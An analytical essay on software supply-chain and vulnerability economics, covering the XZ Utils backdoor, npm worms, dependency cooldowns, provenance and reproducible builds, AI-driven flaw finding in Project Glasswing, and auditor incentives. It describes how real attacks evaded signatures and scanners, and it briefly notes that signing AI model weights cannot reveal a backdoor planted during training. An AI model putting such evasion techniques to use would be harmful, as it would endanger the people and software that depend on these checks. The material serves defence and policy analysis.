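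According to Decipher (2025), the Shai-Hulud worm, which attacked npm in September 2025, could spread by adding malicious code to every package that a victim's stolen credentials gave it access to. It also posted stolen secrets publicly. Aleinikov (2026), in *npm Supply Chain Attack Mitigation That Actually Works*, reports that GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages. Even a maintainer with a well-protected account could be infected by installing a colleague's package.

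### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. For years, Lasse Collin maintained it almost alone. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. In spring 2022, other accounts complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow, and one wrote that nothing would improve without a new maintainer. Collin replied that this was an unpaid hobby project and that long-term mental health problems limited what he could do. He gave Jia Tan a larger role, and by March 2023 Jia Tan was publishing releases. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was. The complaining accounts have no other known history, which suggests they were part of the same operation.

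On 24 February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of XZ with a backdoor. Most of the backdoor's code was in the public repository, in binary files that looked like damaged test data. These files did nothing without a script that appeared only in the release archive, the packaged download from which Linux distributions build their own copies. On some distributions, the program that handles remote logins loads the XZ library, so the backdoor would have let anyone with a certain secret key run commands without logging in.

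Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor by accident while measuring database performance on a test version of Debian, a Linux distribution. Maric recounts that Freund noticed the login program using surprising amounts of processor time even when logins failed at once, which added a delay of about half a second. Freund traced the problem to the XZ library and its build scripts, and disclosed the backdoor on 29 March 2024. The infected releases had been out for five weeks and had reached test versions of several distributions, but not the stable versions that most servers run.

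Several checks were in place, but none stopped the release. Anyone could read the repository, but the script that activated the backdoor wasn't in it. The release carried a valid signature because Jia Tan, the attacker, really was a maintainer. Google's free testing service ran the XZ code with random inputs, but in 2023 Jia Tan had arranged for it to skip a feature that the backdoor later used. A tool that looks for memory errors did produce warnings after the release, but Jia Tan worked with a packager for Fedora, another distribution, to explain them away and get rid of them.

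The packagers could also have compared the archive with the repository. But archives of this kind normally contain generated scripts that the repository lacks, so almost every project would have shown a harmless mismatch. Checking so many false alarms would have taken a lot of work, and each distribution could hope that another had done it. Companies worth trillions of dollars depended on the weakest party, an exhausted volunteer.

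### Does waiting mean letting others get hacked?

Many projects use programs such as GitHub's Dependabot, which propose an update as soon as a new version of a package appears. In November 2025, the developer William Woodruff proposed waiting before updating, a practice now called a dependency cooldown. As *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier 2026) reports, he examined ten prominent attacks and found that most were detected less than a week after they began. He estimated that a seven-day delay would reduce exposure by 80–90% at no cost.

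Paterson (2026) objected in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that the delay works only because other people install the package first. Brockmeier quotes Paterson calling these people "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". On this view, if everyone waited a week, they would all get hacked a week later.

Woodruff accepted that a cooldown is a form of free riding but disagreed about whom its users rely on. He replied in the forum thread *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, which the user carlana had opened to discuss the essay of that name. He wrote that security companies compete to find malware first, and that they, not victims, had detected the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. The attacks did have victims, but detection did not depend on them.

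The dispute is over how many malicious releases are discovered only because people install them. Suppose that, of 100 malicious releases, scanners find 80 within three days without any help, victims discover another 15 within three days of wide installation, and the last 5 stay hidden for much longer. A single user who waits three days while others install avoids 95 of the releases. If everyone waits three days, they avoid only 80, because nobody has installed the other 15 and noticed a problem. Woodruff argues that the 15 is actually close to zero. XZ Utils is a counterexample, since a user found it and no scanner did. But even if Paterson is right about the 15, universal waiting still avoids the 80.

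Evidence on detection times supports short delays against one kind of attack. In GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, a review of 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 found that a delay could have filtered out most of them. Attackers who took over the popular packages chalk and debug in September 2025 had about two hours before npm removed their versions. In May 2026, outsiders spotted an attack on TanStack, a family of web development tools, within about 20 minutes, according to InfoQ (2026). That was still too slow for Grafana Labs, which makes widely used monitoring software and reports that the attack reached it the same day.

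Malicious packages that are obscure go unnoticed for much longer. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020), a study of earlier attacks, found that a malicious package was available for 209 days on average before anyone publicly reported it. The median was 67 days, so a few very long cases raised the average. Another study from that year, *Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages*, found 339 new malicious packages, a fifth of which had survived for more than 400 days and gained over 1,000 downloads each. More recently, *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes a campaign of eight packages that began in August 2023 and was discovered only in October 2026.

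All these figures leave out attacks that nobody has found yet, so they make detection look faster than it is. They also measure only the time until discovery, and the danger may continue after that. *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023) found that 72% of the malicious packages it tracked remained available after discovery, partly because some copies of the Python registry keep packages that the registry has deleted.

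Scanning alone does not make it safe to install a new release immediately. In July 2026, npm began scanning every new package before anyone could install it, which usually takes about five minutes (GitHub, *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, 2026). In September, four packages carrying a worm that had already attacked npm in May got through. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the malicious file was identical and that its hash had been public for months. Another company, Aikido Security, caught it. Waiting a few days before installing gives other companies' scanners time to find what npm's scanner misses, so combining scanning with a delay works better than using either alone.

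### From an option to a default

Few projects chose to delay updates while the delay was optional. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. Only 135 of them, or 9%, turned on the delay in the ten months after GitHub introduced it in July 2025. Most of those chose seven days, and none had abandoned it entirely by the end of the study. Of the 75 projects that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so because an automated tool had warned them. One more project misspelt the setting, so its delay appeared in the configuration file but had no effect.

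In July 2026, GitHub made a three-day delay the default for Dependabot's ordinary updates. A default doesn't depend on enough projects volunteering to wait before the rest follow. Far fewer projects now install a release on its first day, which brings Paterson's objection closer to a real test. Woodruff expects that some people will always want the newest version.

The main drawback is the delay to security fixes, as Willison points out, so Dependabot still proposes known security updates immediately. Some readers of Brockmeier's article saw a loophole in such exceptions, since an attacker with a maintainer's account could label a malicious release as an urgent fix. Another reader answered that an attacker would be unlikely to attach a public vulnerability report to the release, because the report would attract the people most likely to read the code.

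Paterson would rather have the registry hold each new release for some days in a public queue, where scanners and willing testers could examine it before general distribution. The registry would also notify the maintainers, so they would notice a release they had not made. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the queue assigns inspection to the registry and anyone who opts in. Woodruff agrees that a queue would be better but doubts that developers will give up instant distribution.

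Npm has adopted parts of the idea. Its five-minute scan acts as a very short queue. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes an option that holds a release until a maintainer approves it, so a stolen publishing key is not enough to publish one. Maintainers have to turn this option on, although most of the benefit goes to users.

### What signatures, provenance and rebuilding prove

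*SoK* (Abu Ishgair, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) divides software production into three common steps: people write the source code, a build system turns it into a program, and a registry distributes the package. Different kinds of evidence cover different steps.

A signature shows that the holder of a particular key released a file and that nobody has changed it since. Schmid and colleagues stress that it does not show whether the key belongs to a legitimate maintainer, which a person has to judge.

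Provenance is a signed record of where and how a build system produced a package. The best-known rules for it are the Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (Tamanna, Fahl and colleagues, 2024) describes the levels. Level 1 requires a record, and level 2 requires a hosted build system to sign it. Level 3 also requires the system to prevent builds from influencing one another or accessing the signing key.

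The TanStack attack showed a kind of tampering that level 2 does not prevent. According to SLSA (2026), the organisation behind the framework, an outsider submitted a proposed change that ran on the project's build system and left malicious code in a shared cache. The official release process later loaded that code, which took a temporary credential and published 84 infected files. The worm went on to infect more than 170 packages, including some from the AI developer Mistral. Every infected TanStack file carried valid provenance that named the right repository and build process, because the attacker's code was running inside the official build.

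The SLSA project says that a build system meeting level 3 would have blocked this attack. The project has an interest in saying so, but its argument is sound because the attack needed both the shared cache and access to the credential. The project also identifies a simpler check, an alert for releases from failed build runs, that would have flagged the attack. Both runs that published infected packages had failed, but nobody had set up such an alert.

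Registries have meanwhile encouraged maintainers to replace stored publishing keys with short-lived credentials that the build system obtains itself, known as trusted publishing. This removes a common target for thieves but makes the build system more attractive. The worm ChainDrop, which infected 444 packages in August 2026, began with a release that went out through trusted publishing, according to *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), a Russian news report. (TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* gives a much higher count.)

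A reproducible build gives stronger evidence about the build step. The developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps, so that anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. Independent parties can then rebuild the package and compare hashes, much as SolarWinds now compares separate builds of its own software. Comparing hashes does not detect malicious code that was already in the source.

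| Evidence | XZ Utils | SolarWinds | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| Provenance at level 2 | Not in use | Would probably have been valid | Valid |
| Independent rebuild | Matches if it starts from the release archive, differs if it starts from the repository | Would have differed | Would have differed |

The XZ entry matters because distributions usually started from the archive. A perfectly reproducible build would have reproduced the backdoor.

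Adoption depends heavily on who has to do the work. Schmid and colleagues examined the dependencies of 50 heavily used packages in each of two registries. Missing signatures and missing links to source code were common problems in Maven, the main registry for Java, but most problems were rare in npm, which enforces more of the guarantees itself. PyPI reported that about 17% of uploads in 2025 carried a signed provenance record. Tamanna and colleagues studied GitHub discussions from 2021 to 2023 and found that developers struggled with complicated set-up and unclear instructions. Reproducible builds have gone furthest in Debian, where volunteers have worked on them for more than a decade and now reproduce over 90% of packages in their tests.

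For AI models, signing is the most developed of the three. NVIDIA began signing the models in its own catalogue in March 2025, and the Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of a model-signing tool the next month. Like attestation, a signature confirms only that the weights are the ones the developer released, so it would not reveal a backdoor planted during training.

Rebuilding a model to check it is much harder than rebuilding a package. The developer would have to release the training data and code, and even then small differences in rounding would usually produce different weights. Cost is a bigger obstacle. Anyone can recompile XZ Utils in minutes, but repeating a large training run can cost tens of millions of dollars. That is far more than almost any user expects to lose from a hidden backdoor, so individual users have little reason to pay for it.

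## Whether finding more vulnerabilities leaves attackers with fewer

Most flaws in shared software are accidental, unlike the backdoor in XZ Utils, and whoever finds one can report it or use it. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, first presented in 2004, Rescorla doubted that defenders gain much by searching hard to find flaws before attackers do. He argued that if a program contains a great many flaws, defenders will rarely find the ones attackers already know, and each fix they publish will show attackers a flaw that the attackers had missed.

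### How often two searches overlap

Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Attackers know *A* of them, and defenders find and fix *D* at random. On average, the defenders remove *AD*/*N* of the attackers' flaws. If attackers hold 10 of 100 flaws and defenders fix 20, the attackers lose two. If the program instead has 10,000 flaws, the attackers lose 0.02, and defenders would need about fifty times the effort to remove one of the attackers' flaws.

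Real searches aren't random, because people use similar tools and look in similar places. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 flaws are easy to find, and these include all ten of the attackers' flaws and ten of the 20 that defenders fix. The defenders then remove one of the attackers' flaws on average, instead of 0.02. Thor Lancelot Simon raised this objection on a mailing list in 2004, saying that in his experience other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that this was an open question that nobody had studied enough.

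Averages also overstate the defenders' success, since an attacker may need only one working flaw. If attackers know of ten flaws and defenders fix half of all flaws, the chance that all ten are fixed is about 0.1%. That chance rises to 35% if defenders fix 90% of flaws, and to 90% if they fix 99%. Searching is therefore most useful in small programs, where defenders can come close to finding every flaw. This is another reason to keep a chip's root of trust small.

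### When disclosure pays

Rescorla compared two choices for a researcher who finds a flaw. If the researcher reports it, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers exploit the machines whose owners have not yet installed it. Call the damage *C*pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, an attacker may find the flaw later, with probability *p*. That attacker exploits it in secret for a while, causing damage *C*priv, until somebody notices and the public phase follows anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

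*p*(*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub.

If the secret and public phases cause equal damage, disclosure is worthwhile only if rediscovery is more likely than not. If everyone installed fixes at once, the damage in the public phase (*C*pub) would be zero, and disclosure would be worthwhile whenever there was any chance of rediscovery.

To estimate *p*, Rescorla looked for signs that programs were running out of flaws. He took 1,391 flaws from a US government database and estimated when each had entered the code. In four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, the rate of discovery showed no significant decline. When he grouped flaws by the year they were introduced, from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline. The pooled data implied that half of the flaws would be found in roughly three years, though he warned that pooling would exaggerate the decline.

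Even if every flaw resurfaced eventually, Rescorla argued, people would prefer the damage to come later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, discovery by an attacker would have to do about 12% more damage than discovery by a researcher to justify disclosure. At 12% a year, it would have to do 52% more. Rescorla thought this unlikely because exploitation seldom stayed secret for long. That assumption is weak for AI infrastructure, where a spy needs to succeed only once to steal a model's weights.

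Whelan (2004), in *Paper announcement*, replied that a man bailing out a leaking ship may see the water stay level and conclude that bailing is useless. This is a fair point about software as a whole, because developers keep adding new code, but it is less damaging to Rescorla's analysis, which followed particular releases with a fixed set of flaws. A bigger problem is that Rescorla couldn't measure how hard people were looking. A steady rate of discovery could hide a shrinking stock of flaws if the searchers were getting better or more numerous.

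### Older evidence on depletion

Two years later, in *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter studied fifteen versions of OpenBSD over seven and a half years. OpenBSD is an operating system whose developers are known for their attention to security. Code already present at the start of the study period made up 61% of the lines in the latest version and contained 62% of the reported flaws. The rate of reported flaws in this old code fell significantly, but slowly. Half of its flaws survived for at least 2.6 years after the start.

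New code kept adding flaws. Ozment and Schechter found up to 0.033 reported flaws per thousand lines in the code that each version added or changed, and expected these densities to rise as people found more flaws. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both projects became less vulnerable, but that newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

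### How often people find the same flaw

The other way to test Rescorla's argument is to count rediscoveries directly. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) found that just under 8% of the flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 had more than one independent discoverer.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) collected more than 2,600 flaws from the records of Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a rediscovery only when two different parties reported the same flaw. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox because it included duplicates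 generated by Google's own testing software.

These studies compare defenders with other defenders. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) came closer to addressing Rescorla's question. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, obtained a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits (programs that use flaws for which no fix exists), collected between 2002 and 2016. Outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in a typical year, and 40% over all 14 years. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average before its flaw became public.

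These results agree only roughly. If flaws were lost at a steady rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, about 13% would be lost each year, so the true annual rate could be twice the reported figure. Either way, most of the flaws survived for years while defenders searched the same products. If the chance of rediscovery is 40%, disclosure passes Rescorla's test only when secret exploitation does at least 1.5 times as much damage as public exploitation.

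Ablon and Bogart also conclude that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day exploit for almost any target. If so, fixing one flaw changes very little, because the attacker buys or builds another. The equilibrium shifts only when replacements become scarce enough to make an attack noticeably more expensive.

Researchers can also use overlap to estimate how many flaws remain. If two teams each find 100 flaws and have 12 in common, the formula above gives a stock of about 830. The real number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. As the stock shrinks, the overlap should rise.

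### The race to patch

When a vendor publishes a fix, anyone can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. In 2004, Rescorla noted rumours that attackers were already doing this. The economist Ashish Arora and colleagues studied attacks on decoy computers and found that a patch for a previously unknown flaw set off a spike in attacks, which then gradually declined.

Disclosure also puts pressure on vendors to patch. In a study published in 2010, Arora and other colleagues found that making a flaw public made vendors nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Open-source projects patched faster than closed-source companies, and vendors fixed severe flaws faster than minor ones. Rescorla had left this pressure out of his calculation because he knew of no good data on it.

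A patch protects only those who install it. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches estimated that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of flaws under attack. Mass scanning for such flaws typically began after five days. Attackers also need a working exploit, which took a median of 22 days to build in the RAND data.

Suppose that half of the remaining unpatched machines receive the fix in each period of *h* days, and that attackers have an exploit after *T* days. The average machine is then exposed to a working exploit for

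(*h* / ln 2) × 0.5^(*T*/*h*) days.

| Time to patch half the machines | Exploit after 22 days | Exploit after 1 day |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days | 60 days exposed | 78 days exposed |
| 7 days | 1.1 days exposed | 9.1 days exposed |

Faster exploits hurt operators who patch quickly the most in relative terms, because these operators lose nearly all of their head start. Operators who patch slowly were already exposed most of the time. Fast patching is still by far the better policy in both columns.

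AI appears to be speeding up both attackers and defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that serious flaws found by its Mythos model take two weeks to patch on average, not counting the time users take to install the patch. Google reported in November that criminals were using language models to reverse-engineer patches and exploit the flaws those patches fixed. Zorz's *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (2026) describes a flaw in a widely used compression library that was already under attack in October, while users were still being told to update. One case can't show how long attackers now need on average to exploit a flaw, and there is little comparable data for 2026.

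The usual disclosure policy gives a vendor 90 days before the finder publishes the details, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first. Waiting was fairly safe when rediscovery was rare. In the RAND collection, outsiders typically found less than 1% of the flaws in any 90-day period. But if ten groups of attackers run similar AI models on the same code, and each has an independent 2% chance of finding a given flaw in that time, the chance that at least one finds it is 18%. This risk is a reason for a shorter deadline, especially for flaws that a publicly available model can find.

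### Project Glasswing

Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven other organisations, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They were to use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, to find flaws in critical software before attackers had similar tools. The project soon had about 50 partners, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) announced about 150 more in June.

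The partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first weeks. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities between April and July. Anthropic considers this an undercount because it surveyed only some of the partners.

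Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By late May, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Human reviewers, mostly at independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these serious ones. They confirmed that 91% were real and 62% were as serious as Mythos had rated them. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75.

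In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of them. He also criticised Anthropic for withholding the details that would let outsiders check its figures.

The gap has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses Anthropic's own public ledger of its open-source findings:

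| | 8 September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total findings | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Made public | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |
| Marked as duplicates | 2 | 1,670 |

The ledger gained nearly 12,000 new findings but only 15 new fixes in two months, a difference too large for incomplete records alone to explain. Still, VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, overstates the problem when it calls this a staggering failure. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can see only the open-source part of the project, while companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch their own products. The ledger is incomplete even for the open-source part, since VulnCheck has found 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed.

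Mozilla, which makes Firefox, did much better. According to Anthropic, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla can patch flaws quickly because it writes its own fixes and sends them to users automatically. The result also suggests that the stock of flaws was much larger than earlier discoveries had implied. Firefox had been growing less vulnerable by the measures of Shi and colleagues, yet a stronger search found hundreds more flaws.

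It is uncertain how much of this improvement comes from the model itself. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concluded from public evidence that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws. Its practical advantage in finding them was unclear, partly because spending on finding flaws had risen sharply at the same time. This combination is difficult for defenders because better exploitation shortens the time they have to patch.

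### Are flaws becoming scarcer?

The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger are the closest thing to a new measurement of rediscovery. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) recorded only two in September. By November they made up 4.4% of all findings, or 23% of public findings if all the duplicates are public. Garrity, who also wrote VulnCheck's November analysis, takes the rise as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the same flaws first. He may be right, but Anthropic updates the ledger in large, infrequent batches, so the rise may partly reflect when someone sorted the records. Some duplicates may also be repeated reports from the same model.

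Another hint comes from dnsmasq, a small program that handles network addresses on many devices. OpenAI said its tool had independently identified the code behind four of six flaws that the project later fixed. This share is much higher than the older rediscovery rates, but a company is likely to publicise its best cases.

There is also little evidence on exploitation. VulnCheck knows of attacks on only two of the 442 flaws whose discovery is credited to Anthropic. This could mean that attackers seldom know about the flaws defenders find, as Rescorla argued. It could also mean that the fixes arrived in time, that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, or that some attacks went unnoticed.

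AI can help attackers search as well. Return to the program with 10,000 flaws, where attackers know 10 and defenders have fixed 20, and multiply both numbers by the same factor:

| Increase in both searches | Attackers know | Defenders have fixed | Attackers can still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 10 | 20 | about 10 |
| 10× | 100 | 200 | 98 |
| 100× | 1,000 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 250× | 2,500 | 5,000 | 1,250 |
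| 500× | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

The number of flaws attackers can use rises at first, because defenders have fixed few of the flaws attackers find. It falls only once defenders have fixed more than half of all the flaws. Anthropic expects a similar pattern, with a dangerous period of rapid discovery and slow patching before software becomes much safer. But the decline in the second half of the table depends on defenders fixing what they find. If they fix only a tenth as many flaws at each step, attackers at 500× can still use 4,500.

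The number of vulnerabilities available to attackers is probably shrinking in a few products, such as Firefox, whose owners can patch quickly. There is no good evidence that it is shrinking across shared software as a whole. Most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic has found in open-source software have no recorded fix, and attackers can still exploit a flaw that defenders have found but not fixed. Patches can also add new flaws. The Hacker News cites two security companies that found AI-written patches introduced new risks. It also cites a figure that roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security weakness.

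### Too many reports, too few maintainers

AI has made vulnerability reports easy to write but not as easy to check. Suppose a report costs $5 to generate and has a 1% chance of earning a $1,000 reward. The sender receives $10 per report on average, so sending thousands is profitable even though 99% are worthless. The maintainer loses hours reading them.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer tool that billions of devices use, ended the project's cash rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026. The programme had uncovered 87 confirmed flaws since 2019, but in 2025 fewer than one report in twenty was genuine, and Stenberg blamed a flood of low-quality AI reports. Ending the rewards removed the financial incentive to send junk reports, but it also removed one reason for skilled researchers to look for flaws.

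Better models have not removed the burden on maintainers. In October, Anthropic launched a scanning service that sends findings to maintainers who opt in, with less human checking beforehand. VulnCheck reports that of the service's 34 published reports to curl, the maintainers had decided 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. They confirmed 24% of the reports they assessed, which is far better than one in twenty but well below the 91% that human reviewers confirmed in Anthropic's earlier sample. The samples differ, since the earlier one covered many projects and included only flaws the model had rated serious.

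Suppose a maintainer has 20 hours a week and needs two hours to check a report and another ten to fix a real flaw. If 5% of reports are genuine, each fix takes 50 hours, including the time spent checking false reports, so the maintainer completes 0.4 fixes a week. If 24% are genuine, the maintainer completes about 1.1 a week, and if 91% are, about 1.6. Raising the share to 100% would add almost nothing, because most of the time already goes to writing fixes. Several maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down for this reason. Paying people to write and test patches would probably improve security more than another round of scanning.

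### Patching pressure and the November 2026 outages

Operators face similar pressure when the patches arrive. If each urgent update has a 0.1% chance of taking a system down, ten updates a month give a 1% chance of an outage each month, and a hundred give nearly 10%. Testing updates first reduces that risk but leaves the flaws unpatched for longer.

A run of outages in November 2026 drew attention to this drawback. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes them. Microsoft's email and workplace tools failed on 11 November. Two days later, a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase had trouble with payments on 16 November, and Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency reported problems the next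 day.

Only the NSA's outage has a reported link to AI-driven patching. AI had helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, and everyone was urged to update in an October alert. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including the NSA's, did "not come back up" after that patching. The agency said only that the network had gone down during scheduled routine maintenance.

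The other cases are weaker evidence. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer. It did not say what the fix was for, but said AI had not caused the outage. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. The government and the companies found no sign that the failures were connected or that an attack had caused them. Large systems fail often enough that several outages can happen in the same week by chance.

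Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the PHP updates caused some other limited outages and delays, so hurried patching does cause disruption. The extent of that disruption is unknown, as is the number of break-ins the updates prevented.

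## Auditors and certificates: whether the check is real

A company that buys software or computing usually can't see how quickly its supplier installs patches or who holds the supplier's keys, so it asks for an auditor's report. In the United States this is usually a SOC 2 report, for which an accounting firm examines the supplier's security controls, such as its rules on access, backups and updates. ISO 27001 is an international standard with a similar purpose. The supplier normally chooses the auditor, pays the fee and provides most of the evidence.

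In the inspection game, the inspector gained from catching a violation, but an auditor paid by the client may lose money by catching one. Suppose a client pays $20,000 a year and will stay for five years if it keeps passing. Failing the client would cost the auditor $100,000 in fees. If passing an insecure client has a 1% chance of causing a scandal that costs the auditor $5 million, the expected loss from passing it is only $50,000. The auditor therefore does better by passing the client, and does even better by not looking closely.

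### What makes a certificate informative

Suppose a certificate brings a supplier *V* in extra sales. Getting it costs a secure firm *C*ₛ and an insecure firm *C*ᵢ, including any work needed to pass. The certificate separates the two kinds of firm only if

*C*ₛ < *V* < *C*ᵢ.

Suppose a certificate is worth $200,000 to a firm. A strict audit might cost a secure firm $50,000 in fees and paperwork, while an insecure firm would also have to spend $300,000 on repairs, so only the secure firm would get the certificate. If the certificate were worth $500,000, the insecure firm would pay for the repairs and get it too. Buyers could then no longer use the certificate to tell which firms had been insecure, but the audit would have improved security.

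When a lax audit costs every supplier $6,000, secure and insecure suppliers both buy it. A customer who believed that 60% of suppliers were secure therefore has no reason to change that estimate after seeing a certificate.

Even a fairly strict audit can become uninformative if firms can hide their failures. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and passes an insecure firm one time in five. An insecure firm that keeps trying new auditors will spend $100,000 on average, over five attempts, to get a certificate worth $200,000. Every insecure firm therefore ends up certified. If failures were public and a firm could try only once, a fifth of insecure firms would pass, and a certificate would raise a customer's estimate of the chance that a firm is secure from 60% to about 88%.

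### Website seals that attracted worse sites

In the 2000s, many websites displayed seals from organisations that certified their privacy practices. A seal should raise a rational visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites obtain it more often than untrustworthy ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) tested whether they did by comparing the members of two certifiers, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, with about half a million popular sites. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to websites with single-use email addresses, installed the programs they offered and recorded any spam or spyware.

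| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 2.5% |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. A fee can produce this result. If a seal is worth $5,000 to a well-known shop and $20,000 to a site that visitors have reason to doubt, only the second will buy it for $8,000.

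TRUSTe earned money only when it certified a site. Edelman cites a report that TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. Its terms prohibited users from relying on its certifications.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, replying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. These figures show that TRUSTe did some work, but not that it rejected the right applicants. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor measured spam and unwanted software, while TRUSTe's rules were mostly about disclosing how a site used personal data, so a site could follow them and still send hundreds of emails a week. Edelman answers that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. He also disclosed that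 he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

Complex sites could be more likely both to seek a seal and to fail automated tests, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. TRUSTe's members still did worse. The evidence that BBBOnLine's seal was better is weak. Only three of its members failed, compared with about seven expected at the average rate. For complex sites, Edelman's table shows a negative association between the seal and trustworthiness, although he describes it as positive in the text.

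BBBOnLine did examine applicants in more detail, but it had a backlog and had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the privacy programme to new applicants. TRUSTe's easier seal survived, perhaps because some visitors never learned to discount it. Its early members also gave it a good name. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy by Edelman's measure, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 certified in January 2006. (He had to judge the earlier members by their later behaviour.)

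### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Changing who pays the auditor can change what the auditor reports. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants likely to pollute heavily had been required to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Auditors had to renew their licence every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their licence for false reports. Many were evidently still not taking all the measurements, because plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

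The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
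- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and most of the readings fell just below it. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system reduced this share by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

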